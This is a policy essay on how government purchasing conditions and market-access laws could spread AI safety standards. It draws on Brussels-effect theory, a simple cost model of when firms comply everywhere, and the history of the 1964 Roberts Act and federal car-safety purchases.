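# Government Purchasing and Market Access as Levers for AI Safety Standards: Precedents from Other Regulated Technologies

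## Buying rules, market access rules and AI safety standards

Governments can make private companies' products safer by refusing to buy those that fall short of a standard, or by banning their sale. Public authorities have used both methods on cars, computers, vaccines and ships, and several now use them on artificial intelligence. Can one government's conditions for buying AI change how companies build it for everyone, including customers in countries that set no conditions?

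Polsky and Doty (2024), who work on public buying, argued in *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* that California's purchasing terms could become national or even global standards in practice. They reasoned that the state spends a great deal and that AI companies do not want to sell different products in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Both reasons need checking, because a state with a large budget may not account for a large share of AI sales, and a company that runs its model on its own servers can often switch a feature on for just one customer.

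### Two kinds of rule

A purchasing rule is a condition that a government or other large buyer sets for the goods and services it buys. A city that buys chatbots only from companies that disclose their error rates has a purchasing rule. A market access rule is a legal condition for selling or operating in a territory, whoever the customer is. If the national parliament required the same disclosure by law, a bank or a private school would get the error rates too. The trade agreement between the EU and Canada, whose text appears in Lewik's *Article 4.1 Scope and definitions for Chapter Four CETA*, separates the two kinds of rule by excluding the specifications that government bodies write for their own purchases from its chapter on product regulations.

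A purchasing rule binds only companies that choose to sell to the government. But it can also reach companies that never deal with the government, through a flow-down, a contract term that the main supplier must impose on its own suppliers. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, describes a US Department of Energy AI clause that flows down to subcontractors at every tier. A market access rule binds everyone within its scope, though the scope may be narrow. For example, Illinois passed a law in 2026 on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

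The penalties also differ. A supplier that breaks a purchasing rule can lose the contract, and in the United States it may also face a claim under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that obtain public money through false statements. Under the Illinois law, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer at the revenue threshold, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, so losing a big government customer could easily cost it more. A ban on sale is far harsher than either, because the company loses every customer in the territory.

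Under a purchasing rule, the buyer has to check compliance, and AI buyers are often poorly equipped to do so. Polsky and Doty describe an agency comparing bids for translation software when one vendor refused to disclose its accuracy figures, calling them proprietary. Checking is even harder for the most advanced models. Tillipman notes that agency buying teams generally lack the expertise, test facilities and classified threat information to judge what a model could do in a cyberattack. They therefore rely on a central body that tests once for everyone. Market access rules usually have a regulator to check compliance, but regulators also depend heavily on what developers tell them. Illinois adds an independent yearly audit, starting in 2028.

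Purchasing rules are generally quicker to write and to withdraw. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which covered AI safety and government purchasing among other things, was issued in October 2023 and revoked by the next administration in January 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) urged the Trump administration to put its planned review of new models into a statute because the next president could easily reverse an order. Tillipman is less worried. FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for US agencies, began as guidance from the White House budget office and Congress later wrote it into law, and Tillipman expects the same to happen with AI rules. The weakness of statutes is delay. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, record that the EU revised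 the timetable for several duties in its AI Act after the Act was in force.

### Where a safety condition can enter a purchase

A public purchase usually starts when an agency identifies a need and publishes a request for proposals. Companies submit bids by a closing date, the agency compares them, and the winner signs a contract. If only one supplier can do the job, the agency may negotiate with it directly. A safety condition can enter this process at four points. Suppose a health ministry wants a language model to draft letters to patients, and also wants some assurance that the model will not help anyone make a biological weapon.

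The ministry could start by refusing bids from any company whose model has not gone through an approved test for dangerous abilities. US officials already have a version of this power, because they must decide whether a bidder is "responsible" before they award a contract. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring developers to complete a government-designed evaluation and get approval for release before they could win a federal contract.

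The ministry could also put the condition in the technical specification, which describes what it is buying. It might require the model to refuse a given share of dangerous requests in a set test. Procurement law limits what a specification may contain. The European Union's *Directive 2014/25/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), which covers utilities, lets buyers specify performance or function but normally forbids them to name a particular make or process.

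Scoring is gentler than a pass/fail requirement, since a bidder without the safety feature loses points but can still win. The European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) allows buyers to score quality, technical merit and social or environmental characteristics alongside cost. Tillipman thinks a scoring advantage is often more powerful at first than a pass/fail requirement, because suppliers adjust before anyone has announced a requirement. That depends on the weights. Suppose safety carries 10 points out of 100 and price carries 60, with the cheapest bid getting all 60 and the others a proportionate share. A supplier that scores nothing on safety can then make up the 10 points by bidding one-sixth less than its rival. Many buyers also hardly score quality at all. ECOS's *Public procurement to focus on long-term value, instead of short-term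 price tag* (2026) reports that more than 60% of EU public contracts go to the cheapest offer.

The contract terms come last. They matter more for AI than for most goods because a supplier can change the model after the sale. The ministry could oblige the winner to repeat the tests for each new version and to report accidents. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 150 US public agencies led by the city of San José, published standard clauses in 2024 that require a vendor to fill in a fact sheet on its system's training data, performance and biases, and to keep it accurate. Use of such terms looks patchy so far. In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, Kim and Kesari (2026) analysed thousands of state AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and found that the great majority had no provisions on transparency, fairness or accountability.

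### How much governments buy

The usual argument for purchasing rules starts from the size of the public budget. OECD's *Size of public procurement* puts government purchases in 2023 at 12.7% of GDP and 29.9% of total government spending across OECD member countries, most of them rich. The share of GDP was down from 13% in 2021. Polsky and Doty estimate that in the United States, federal agencies alone buy nearly $700 billion of goods and services a year.

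These numbers are a poor guide to how much of any one product governments buy. The total includes new roads and the goods and services that governments buy from private producers and pass on to households, as Our World in Data's *Government procurement spending as share of GDP* (2025) explains. Health accounts for 29.7% of the spending and defence for 9.9%. Governments are the main buyers in construction, health and education, according to the OECD's *2025 Global Public Procurement Forum* (2025), but they are minor customers for many other products. The 13% total could include nearly all of a country's vaccines and almost none of its video games.

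For AI, a purchasing condition's influence depends on the share of a developer's revenue that comes from buyers who impose it. Few public figures are available. OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* puts US federal contracts related to AI at $3.3 billion in 2022, about half a percent of the annual federal total above. The AI business has grown enormously since then, so this figure is a poor guide to the present, but it shows that a government's total budget can be far larger than its spending in the relevant market.

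Public buyers also do not act as a single buyer. In 2023, regions, states, cities and other governments below the national level accounted for 62.5% of procurement spending in OECD countries. If each government sets different requirements, their combined spending gives none of them much extra influence over suppliers. Casey warns in *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* that the fifty US states could end up with fifty purchasing standards.

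### What an AI safety standard could require

Laws and voluntary codes for frontier developers have started to look alike. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine of them as they stood in June 2026. All nine called for developers to assess the risks of their models, take steps to reduce them, and publish a safety framework, a document that sets out how the company will do both. Four requirements behind this general agreement are specific enough for a buyer or regulator to demand.

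One safety practice is testing for dangerous capabilities before release. The developer, or someone it hires, checks whether the model could help build a biological weapon, break into computer networks or escape its operator's control. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary document that developers can use to show compliance with the AI Act. Its safety chapter (artificialintelligenceact.eu) commits signatories to go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable, and otherwise to hold it back, restrict it or withdraw it. The Code makes a considerable concession to the companies by letting them write the criteria for "acceptable" themselves.

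Another is protecting the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who steals a copy of them has the model and can try to remove its safeguards. The EU code is unusually concrete about the attackers signatories must plan for, who include a group comparable to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The requirement does not apply to models weaker than one whose weights anyone can already download.

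Incident reporting means telling the authorities when something goes wrong. The EU code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Illinois allows 72 hours, or 24 if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Outside audit is the most disputed of the four, and the term covers two different jobs. Under the Illinois law, an auditor checks whether the developer meets its obligations. Under the EU code, an external evaluator tests the model itself, although a developer can skip this step if its model is similar to one already considered safe or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. CSIS found that legislators in both California and New York included mandatory outside evaluation in their bills but later removed it.

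Most of the benefit of these requirements goes to people other than the buyer, which makes them awkward to impose through purchasing. A health ministry has its own reasons to care whether a model gets a patient's dosage right, but it gains very little if the developer secures the model's weights, because the people harmed by a theft could be anywhere. Agencies that set their own requirements will tend to ask for accuracy and privacy, so a demand for weight protection will probably have to come from higher in government.

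Much of what governments write into AI contracts has nothing to do with safety in this sense. They negotiate price, who owns the data, and whether the supplier may train on it. Some terms are political, such as the Energy Department clause on "unbiased AI principles", which applies to every tier of subcontractor. Those principles follow from a presidential order against "woke AI". Purchasing terms can even conflict with safety measures, and *Tech Nonprofits to Feds* (2026), from the digital rights group EFF, objected to new federal purchasing rules for that reason. So the spread of data and neutrality clauses from one contract to the next does not establish that safety terms would spread too.

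### Design standards, performance standards and proof

A standard can fix the means or the end. A design standard names the device or method to be used: a building rule might call for a steel door of a certain thickness. A performance standard names the result and leaves the method to the maker, so the same rule might call for any door that holds back a fire for thirty minutes. Trade law leans towards the second kind. The WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* tells governments to regulate products by performance rather than design wherever appropriate. (Trade lawyers keep the word "standard" for voluntary specifications and call the mandatory ones "technical regulations", as ANSI's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022) explains. Writers on AI policy use "standard" for both.)

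In AI, a design standard might require developers to filter certain material out of the training data, while a performance standard might cap the rate at which attackers can bypass the model's refusals. Because AI methods change every few months, a design standard would quickly become outdated and could shut out a better method. A performance standard avoids this problem but needs a test that people trust. The EU code is closer to a performance standard. It calls for safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and offers data filtering only as one example, but it sets no numerical threshold. The duty to publish a safety framework fits neither type well, since it prescribes a procedure and a document, and a developer could satisfy it with a weak plan.

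Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection or certification that shows a product meets a standard. For a fire door, a laboratory burns a sample and issues a certificate, so the builder's customers can rely on the door without understanding fire testing. Royall (2025), in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI*, points out that many goods governments buy have a system like this, with clear requirements and accredited independent laboratories, and that AI had none. Without one, a purchasing rule may rely on the supplier's own word that its product complies.

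### Spillover

A spillover is a change in products, firms or laws outside the purchases or territory that a rule covers. It can happen in two ways.

De facto spillover happens when firms apply a rule outside its legal reach because that suits them. For example, Section 508 of the US Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use, but it does not regulate private customers. Tillipman writes that vendors nevertheless found it cheaper to build accessibility into their ordinary products than to keep separate versions for federal agencies. Other large buyers then began asking for the same accessibility paperwork. Tillipman gives no figures for how far this went, but the mechanism is clear, and advocates of AI purchasing rules are counting on it.

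De jure spillover happens when other governments or international bodies write a similar rule into law. New York's law on frontier developers originally differed from California's in its definitions, duties and penalties. In March 2026 New York amended it to match, which IAPP's *The new frontier* calls the "Sacramento Effect". The phrase plays on the "Brussels effect", Anu Bradford's name for the spread of EU rules through the pull of the EU market. David Vogel's earlier term, the "California effect", describes how a large, strict market raises standards elsewhere.

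Similar laws in two places do not prove that one caused the other. CSIS doubts that the Brussels effect explains why American and European rules on frontier AI resemble each other, because the same few companies, academics and campaign groups helped shape all of them over the same two or three years. California's influence on New York is easier to establish, because New York had already enacted a different version of its law before rewriting it along the lines of California's.

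## When a firm applies one market's rule everywhere

A company that meets a strict rule in one market can still sell products that don't meet it elsewhere. Some companies do, while others make all their products to the stricter standard. The usual explanation starts with Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995), a book on consumer and environmental rules that disputed the popular belief that free trade lowers standards.

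That belief drew on American company law. A US company can register in any state and do business in all the others, so states competed for registration fees by loosening their rules, and Delaware won. Critics of globalisation expected countries to compete for factories in the same way. David Vogel, a political scientist, described a pull in the opposite direction, known as the California effect. Manufacturers who want to sell in a large, rich, strict market must redesign their products for it. They may then find it cheaper to make only the new version, and they have a reason to want the same rule at home.

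Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, conclude that the effect is more likely for rules about a product than for rules about how a factory makes it. They quote the political scientist Fritz Scharpf's point that nobody can distinguish steel made in a dirty furnace from steel made with the most expensive emission controls. A steelmaker therefore gains nothing with its customers by cleaning up a plant the rule does not cover.

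### Bradford's five conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, applied this reasoning to the EU. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) sets out five conditions, all of which she considers necessary, for one government's rules to spread through markets alone. She developed the theory in a 2020 book of the same name.

The market must account for a large share of the firm's business, and that share varies between firms in the same industry. *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version of Bradford's article, gives the example of an EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars. The directive had little influence on American carmakers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, but EU rules did affect Japanese and Korean makers with a strong European business.

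The government also needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write a workable rule and the power to punish firms that ignore it. Without that, firms can sell non-compliant goods even inside the territory, so there is no compliant version to spread to other markets. Bradford thought many fast-growing Asian economies had the customers but would need time to build the institutions.

The rule must be strict, because a firm can use one version everywhere only if that version also satisfies the laws of other places. By Bradford's account, the United States led in consumer and environmental regulation until the 1980s, and European firms adjusted to its rules. The EU then overtook it. If one country is stricter on one point and a second country on another, a firm with a single version may end up doing more than either law requires. But if two laws contradict each other, no single version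 can satisfy both. Large markets are also not always strict. Vogel and Kagan report a warning from the political scientist Miles Kahler that rich countries may prefer lax rules in fields such as finance and telecommunications, and may export those instead.

The target of the rule must be unable to move away easily, or what Bradford calls inelastic. European shoppers will stay in Europe whatever the EU requires of toys, so a toymaker has to comply or lose them. Money is more mobile, so a heavy EU tax on financial trades could send the trading to other cities. After the Enron accounting scandal, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, then widely seen as the world's strictest law on corporate governance. A decade later, scholars still disagreed about whether it had raised standards worldwide or driven foreign companies off American stock exchanges.

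Finally, the firm must find it difficult or expensive to divide its production between strict and lax markets. Bradford (2021) said in an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, that this condition is the most important in the theory because it separates rules that firms merely obey from rules that they extend to other markets. The obstacle can be legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the merger could not go ahead anywhere, although American authorities had cleared it, because two companies cannot merge in only one country. The obstacle can also be practical. An American farmer who grows genetically modified crops for one market and ordinary crops for another has to keep pollen, machinery, storage and shipping containers separate, so some farmers grow only EU-approved varieties. Economies of scale can also make a single version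 cheaper, and some firms do not want to tell customers elsewhere that Europeans get better protection.

Many products and policies are easy to vary by market. Film companies put region codes on DVDs so that they could set different prices and release dates around the world, and a multinational can give its European staff longer holidays without changing anyone else's. Bradford also concedes that when a firm cannot separate its markets, the obstacle may be temporary, since the firm has a reason to develop technology that would let it do so.

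Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, add that a rule spreads this way only if some firms sell both in the market that sets it and elsewhere. They contrast chemicals, a global industry in which EU rules spread widely, with metals, where most firms were regional and hardly any could spread the rules abroad.

### Comply, leave or make a separate version

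Siegmann and Anderljung split the firm's problem into two decisions. The firm first decides whether the regulated market is worth keeping. If it is, the firm compares the profit from selling the compliant product elsewhere with the profit from selling a non-compliant one there. Their comparison includes lost sales, extra production costs, duplicated engineering and the cost of proving compliance. A simplified version, which is not theirs, needs only four amounts:

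- M is the profit at stake with the government that sets the rule, before the cost of complying.
- C is the cost of complying there.
- W is the net cost of extending the compliant product to everyone else, including any sales lost because it is dearer or less attractive.
- S is the cost of keeping a separate version.

The firm stays in the market if M exceeds C plus the smaller of W and S. If it stays, it applies the rule everywhere when W is below S and makes a separate version when S is below W. All four quantities could be measured in millions of dollars a year.

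| M | C | W | S | Gain from complying everywhere | Gain from a separate version | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 25 | 22 | Complies everywhere |
| 12 | 10 | 5 | 8 | −3 | −6 | Leaves |
| 40 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 22 | 29 | Makes a separate version |

The gains are measured against leaving, which scores zero. With M at 12, the firm could afford to comply with the rule itself but not to run the rest of its business around it, so it leaves. The United States made a similar choice when the European Community banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. It kept its own rules and lost an important export market. Vogel and Kagan report that the political scientist Sebastiaan Princen attributed this to the high cost of meeting the European standard. Changing the rules on fur trapping to keep European customers was much cheaper, and the United States gave way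 on those.

When a separate version is cheap to make, the rule doesn't spill over to other markets, however large the regulated market is. In the last row, the firm would still make two versions if M were 400, because the choice between W and S doesn't depend on M. *Selective confusion* (2025) describes companies choosing in this way under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest online platforms treat rivals and use data. The companies applied some of the Act's obligations outside the EU, but rarely those over which the European Commission had opened proceedings against them.

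Market size affects the second decision indirectly, because W depends on how many sales the rule does not cover. Suppose a firm sells 100 million devices a year, a safety feature adds $1 to the cost of each, and a separate version costs $50 million a year to maintain. If a regulator's rule covers 60 million of those devices, upgrading the other 40 million costs $40 million, which is less than maintaining a separate version, so the firm upgrades them all. If the rule comes from a buyer that purchases only 5 million, upgrading the rest would cost $95 million, so the firm maintains a separate version instead.

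W can also be negative. If customers elsewhere will pay for the added safety, extending the rule earns money. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that having a few large firms in a market also favors extending the rule, because if all of them do so, none loses customers to a cheaper rival.

In the model, the rule is permanent and enforced. A firm that expects the next government to repeal it, or expects a waiver, may do nothing for a while.

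### Why a buyer usually has less pull than a regulator

Under a market access rule, M is all of a firm's profit from a territory, but under a purchasing rule it is only the profit from one buyer. The firm in the first row of the table earns 40 in a country, and we assume that a tenth of this comes from the government. If parliament passes a law requiring all products sold in the country to meet a standard, M is 40 and the firm complies everywhere. If the government only makes the same standard a condition of its own purchases, M is 4, so the firm gives up the government's business and keeps the other 36.

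For the purchasing rule to work in this example, M must exceed 15, or 37.5% of what the firm earns in the country. The real threshold is probably a little higher, because the rule no longer covers private customers in the country, and upgrading their products adds to W. The threshold cannot exceed 18, or 45%, because at that point the firm would rather keep a separate version at a cost of 8. Few products depend on government sales for that large a share of their earnings in a country.

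A supplier that loses a government contract can also sell to other customers in the same country, such as banks, while a firm shut out of the whole country has to find customers abroad. Bradford notes that a market has less power over exporters who can sell their goods elsewhere.

But a buyer can pay more, which a regulator usually cannot. In the middle row, the firm leaves because M is only 12. If the buyer raises its price enough to add 4, M becomes 16, and the firm makes a profit of 1 by staying and supplying the compliant product to everyone. The buyer may find the extra 4 hard to justify to the finance ministry, since every other customer gets the safer product too.

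### What a small buyer can still do

A buyer with a small M may still start a spillover by making the standard cheaper or easier for others to adopt. Most research on these routes is about laws, so applying it to purchasing is an inference that must be tested against the histories of particular industries.

One route is for a government to pay for the first development. Much of C may be a one-off engineering cost, and Siegmann and Anderljung point out that a firm does not pay this again when it sells the compliant product in other markets. If 9 of the 10 in C is engineering and a government order covers it, the next customer to ask for the feature adds a cost of only about 1. The US government tried to get airbags into production this way in the 1980s by ordering cars fitted with them. This does not help much when the cost recurs with every sale, as it does if a safeguard makes each answer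 from an AI model slower and more expensive to produce.

A small order can also show that a standard can be met. Manufacturers often tell lawmakers that a proposed standard is impossible or ruinous. Peter Swire, a legal scholar whose work Vogel and Kagan discuss, described a "demonstration effect" that counters this claim. Once producers meet the standard in one place, everyone can see that it is achievable at a reasonable cost. The buyer needs to publish the results, though, and if the trial involves only one supplier, the others can still say that their products are different.

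A buyer that has to check its suppliers may also produce a test method, certificate or form that other buyers can reuse without paying to develop their own. Large organisations did this with the accessibility paperwork that US federal purchasing created. Siegmann and Anderljung expect firms to reuse their compliance documents in other countries as long as the product stays the same, and some customers to take compliance with a respected rule as a sign of quality. This lowers W, possibly below zero. But buyers can adopt a weak test as easily as a good one, and a label may help a supplier sell a product that is not much safer.

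A buyer can also give lawmakers a text to copy. Bradford says that EU rules appeal to governments with small or less skilled administrations partly because the rules are detailed and already exist in many languages. Siegmann and Anderljung call this the blueprint channel. Lawmakers could copy purchasing clauses in the same way if the clauses define their terms well enough. However, a copied text may not have the same effects as the original. Siegmann and Anderljung note that more than a dozen countries took up the EU's 1985 directive on liability for defective products, even though it had led to little litigation in the EU.

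### When firms lobby for the rule

Vogel and Bradford both argue that firms that have already complied help turn a de facto spillover into a de jure one. An exporter that has switched its whole output to the strict standard has already paid C and W. It therefore asks its home government to adopt the same standard, since the law would cost it little or nothing more, while a local competitor that never exported would have to pay the full cost of complying.

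A firm that applies one market's rule everywhere often finds itself on the same side as campaigners. Economists call this a coalition of Baptists and bootleggers, after the preachers and illegal liquor sellers who both had reasons to support bans on legal alcohol sales. Vogel and Kagan think such coalitions can tighten rules on factories as well as on products, even though the ordinary California effect is weak for factory rules. A multinational that has learned to run clean plants in a strict country may gain an advantage, and some goodwill, by calling for the same controls in a laxer country where it also operates. They leave open how often this outweighs the usual business preference for weaker rules.

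A firm with a cheap separate version has much less reason to join in. If W is 8 and S is 1, a law at home would cost it a net 7, because it would spend 8 upgrading its other sales and save only the 1 it spends on the second version. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, similarly argues that businesses that can spread EU rules abroad may instead lobby against them if they find them too burdensome or can get around them by varying the product.

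There are few confirmed cases of this kind of lobbying spreading EU rules. Siegmann and Anderljung say it is common with American and Californian rules, but that researchers had shown it for only one piece of EU regulation, a scheme for auditing companies' environmental management. Some large technology companies called for a US federal privacy law after the EU's data protection regulation passed, but that does not show that they wanted the same law. Ylönen argues in *Reconceptualizing the Brussels Effect amidst the looming tech oligarchy* that companies have lobbied in other countries for privacy laws that look like the EU's while trying to weaken their requirements.

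### How well the theories have held up

Statistical studies give the California effect some support, mostly where Vogel expected it. Perkins and Neumayer (2012), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, found evidence consistent with it in the emission standards of developing countries that export cars and car parts to countries with stricter standards. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, studied American states' spending on reducing pollution between 1977 and 1994 and found that California played a minor role at best. This is only limited evidence against Vogel's account, because much of this spending goes on factories, where he never expected a strong effect. Findings on labour rights are harder to reconcile with the distinction between products and production. Greenhill and co-authors found that a country's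 labour rights depended on those of its trading partners, and less on its overall openness to trade, even though labour rights can't be observed in the finished product.

One of the two main objections to the Brussels effect is that laws converge for other reasons. Governments copy what seems to work, officials meet at conferences, and treaties and trade deals require changes. According to a study by Jonathan Golub that Vogel and Kagan describe, even inside Europe market pressure was only the starting point, and EU legislation spread the strict product standards of Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark to the other member states.

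Supporters have also drawn their evidence from successful cases. If a researcher starts with foreign laws that resemble EU laws and then looks for a link to the European market, they will usually find one. In *The limits of passive power*, Karagiannis (2025) tested the theory on Singapore's competition law, which ought to have been an easy case because others had cited it as a model. The law does contain provisions like the EU's, but Karagiannis traced them to wider international exchanges. In related work on Singapore and Hong Kong, Karagiannis found that Singapore adopted a competition law only when the United States made it a condition of a trade agreement. Hong Kong was more exposed to EU enforcement, yet it resisted for nearly 15 years and acted after Beijing signalled its support. Firms in neither place lobbied for EU-style rules. Karagiannis also compared India, Singapore and Ecuador,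 all of which earlier writers had counted as support for the theory, and found at least two of its necessary steps missing in each.

Karagiannis accepts that these few cases, all from one field of law, may not generalise. They also test only the de jure effect. A manufacturer could still be applying EU product rules in a country whose parliament has never considered them, and Bradford thinks this pattern is more typical.

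Broader data help more with the criticism that cases were hand-picked than with the criticism about causes. Bradford, Chilton and colleagues (2019), in *The Global Dominance of European Competition Law Over American Antitrust Law*, built a dataset of competition statutes and found that countries had imitated the EU's more widely than America's. *The Gravity of Legal Diffusion* reports that countries with larger economies, and those closer to the EU, were more likely to keep their competition laws in line with it. Trade could explain both findings, but they could also arise because neighbouring governments talk to each other more and larger countries have more lawyers to update their statutes.

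Bradford had already allowed for other causes before these objections appeared. *Exporting Standards* says that persuasion, trade conditions and treaties can produce common rules alongside the market. In the 2021 interview she included the appeal of EU laws as templates and the EU's technical help to other governments among the causes of the de jure effect. That is a reasonable description of how laws spread, but it makes the de jure theory hard to refute, since nearly any law that resembles an EU law can count as evidence for it. Almada observes that people now use "Brussels effect" for every kind of influence the EU has on foreign lawmaking. The narrower claim, that firms extend a rule when making different versions for different markets costs too much, is easier to test because evidence could show it to be false.

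Ylönen objects that the theory covers only the EU's influence on others. Companies and foreign governments also influence the EU. They can do little to change the size of its market or move its consumers, but they can flood regulators with misleading advice, hire away their staff, challenge rules in court and threaten retaliation through trade policy. In the model, this means a firm can try to reduce C if lobbying is cheaper than paying it.

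Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, describes an alternative in which no single government sets the rules. Regulators facing an uncertain problem try different approaches, watch one another's results and copy selectively, and the EU learns from others as well as influencing them. Crum places the two accounts on a spectrum and thinks the EU's AI law is closer to mutual learning. If so, a small government whose purchasing rule visibly works could have more influence than its budget alone would give it, and other governments might not copy a rule that works badly even if it came from a large market.

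## Cars: US government orders and the spread of safety equipment

The US government has twice ordered cars for its own fleet with safety equipment that most private buyers did not get. In the 1960s it required 17 safety devices, and in the 1980s it bought cars with driver airbags. Much of this equipment later became standard on all cars. The orders may have contributed to that, but the government was a very small customer, and carmakers were also under pressure from state laws, Senate hearings and threatened regulation.

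### The Roberts Act

Carmakers in the 1950s mostly believed that safety did not sell. Ford built its advertising for the 1956 models around safety features, and Chevrolet outsold it. *Safety Sells* (Albaum 2005), a history of airbag regulation, reports that buyers ordered far more seat belts than Ford had planned for, and that some Ford executives thought sales would have been lower without the campaign. Even so, the belief persisted. In the spring of 1966, Time's essay *Why Cars Must and Can Be Made Safer* quoted Lee Iacocca, then a vice president of Ford, as saying that "styling sells cars and safety does not".

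Kenneth Roberts, a congressman from Alabama, first tried a market access rule, introducing a bill in 1958 to stop manufacturers from shipping cars without "reasonable safety devices", but it won little support. In 1959 he introduced a narrower bill that covered only cars bought by the federal government. The industry and the Eisenhower administration called even this unnecessary. The House passed it three times before Senator Warren Magnuson agreed in 1964 to move it through his committee, in exchange for Roberts's help with a bill on medical care for commercial fishermen.

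The Roberts Act, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 88-515* (1964), forbids the government to buy passenger vehicles for its own use unless they have the safety devices required by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buying agency. Vehicles for combat and field training are exempt. GSA had a year to publish its standards, and manufacturers then had another year and 90 days before the ban took effect. The ban is still law, under the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on acquisition or purchase of motor vehicles by Federal Government*.

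GSA published its list on 30 June 1965, to apply to 1967 models. It issued a separate standard for each device, including *Anchorages for seat belt assemblies*, *Padded instrument panel and visors*, *Safety door latches and hinges*, *Dual operation of brake system* and *Windshield wipers and washers*. Another standard covered steering columns, which often impaled drivers in crashes. The list also included an *Exhaust emission control system*, which was unrelated to crash safety and which California was by then regulating for all new cars. The standards on padding, latches, brakes and exhaust were each one page long.

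### A customer for 60,000 cars

GSA bought about 60,000 cars a year, according to Time. Americans were buying around nine million, so the federal share was about 0.7%. Carmakers already built each model with many combinations of optional equipment, and could have fitted most of GSA's devices to federal cars alone. Yet Time reports that they made about half a dozen of GSA's 17 features standard on all their models, and raised prices by an average of $60.

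At $60 a car, the equipment would have cost $3.6 million for GSA's whole annual order and $540 million for nine million cars. No manufacturer would take on a bill of that size just to keep the federal business. Manufacturers went ahead partly because customers paid the $60. All the big companies were also adding the equipment at about the same time, so none had to worry much about losing sales to a cheaper rival without it.

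Politicians supplied much of the pressure. Two weeks after GSA published its list, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Abraham Ribicoff questioned the heads of General Motors, Ford and Chrysler. Ribicoff and Senator Robert Kennedy pressed them to make GSA's devices standard, or at least to offer them to everyone. Kennedy also asked General Motors how much it had spent on safety research in 1964. The company's first answer was $1.2 million, against profits of $1.7 billion, and national television showed its chairman and president struggling with the question. (General Motors later said the research figure should have been $193 million.)

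The list was useful to the senators because it was specific. An executive can easily agree that cars should be safer, but it is harder to explain why private customers shouldn't get the door latch that the company is about to fit for the Post Office. However, Time attributed the industry's rush to public anger and fear of strict federal and state standards, and did not mention any fear of losing GSA's orders.

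New York acted on seat belts before GSA did. After the state passed a law sponsored by State Senator Edward Speno, the major manufacturers announced in 1961 that anchorages for lap belts would be standard on all 1962 models. They soon promised to make front lap belts standard from January 1964, eight months before President Johnson signed the Roberts Act. This was a de facto spillover from one state's market access rule. New cars already had belt anchorages when GSA listed them in 1965.

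*An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978), a study for the transport department, found that manufacturers had spent more than eight years developing steering columns that absorb the energy of a crash, mainly at a General Motors division. In February 1966 General Motors announced a collapsible column and dual brakes for all its 1967 models. American Motors, which already fitted dual brakes as standard, planned to buy the column from General Motors. Time reported that Ford would have its own version for 1967, but some weeks later reported that Ford meant to keep a rigid shaft for the time being. The rigid shaft met GSA's standard because it sat back from the rim of the wheel. General Motors had therefore gone further than the government asked. GSA's deadline may have affected when it did so, but the rule did not lead to the column's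 invention.

### From a buying list to national law

GSA's list influenced the law more than the market. *Looking Ahead to Safety Action*, a 1966 editorial in the trade magazine *Automotive Fleet*, predicted that GSA's requirements would tend to become minimum levels for the industry and a base for legislation, and they became both within a year.

In March 1966 Johnson sent Congress a fairly mild bill. It would have let the government set safety standards for all cars only if, after two years, it found the existing public and private standards inadequate. Magnuson and Ribicoff wanted mandatory standards sooner and backed an amendment that required interim standards based on GSA's, followed by permanent ones. The manufacturers proposed instead to write voluntary standards together, under an exemption from antitrust law.

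General Motors then badly damaged the industry's case. It had hired private detectives to investigate Ralph Nader, a young lawyer whose book *Unsafe at Any Speed* had come out in November 1965. The detectives looked into Nader's politics, private life and attitude to Jews. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) describes how Jerome Sonosky, the subcommittee's staff director, learned that two men had followed Nader into a Senate office building. Sonosky told Ribicoff, "Senator, I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed." The president of General Motors apologised to Nader at a televised hearing, and the manufacturers' association dropped its opposition in April. Both houses passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act without a vote against it, and Johnson signed it on 9 September 1966.

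Graham (1989), in *Auto Safety*, judges the Act to be as much a failure of corporate strategy as a success for the consumer movement. The rise in American road deaths, from about 38,000 in 1961 to 53,000 in 1966, also mattered. The Roberts Act seems to have had little to do with why Congress wanted a law, but it had much more influence on what the law first required.

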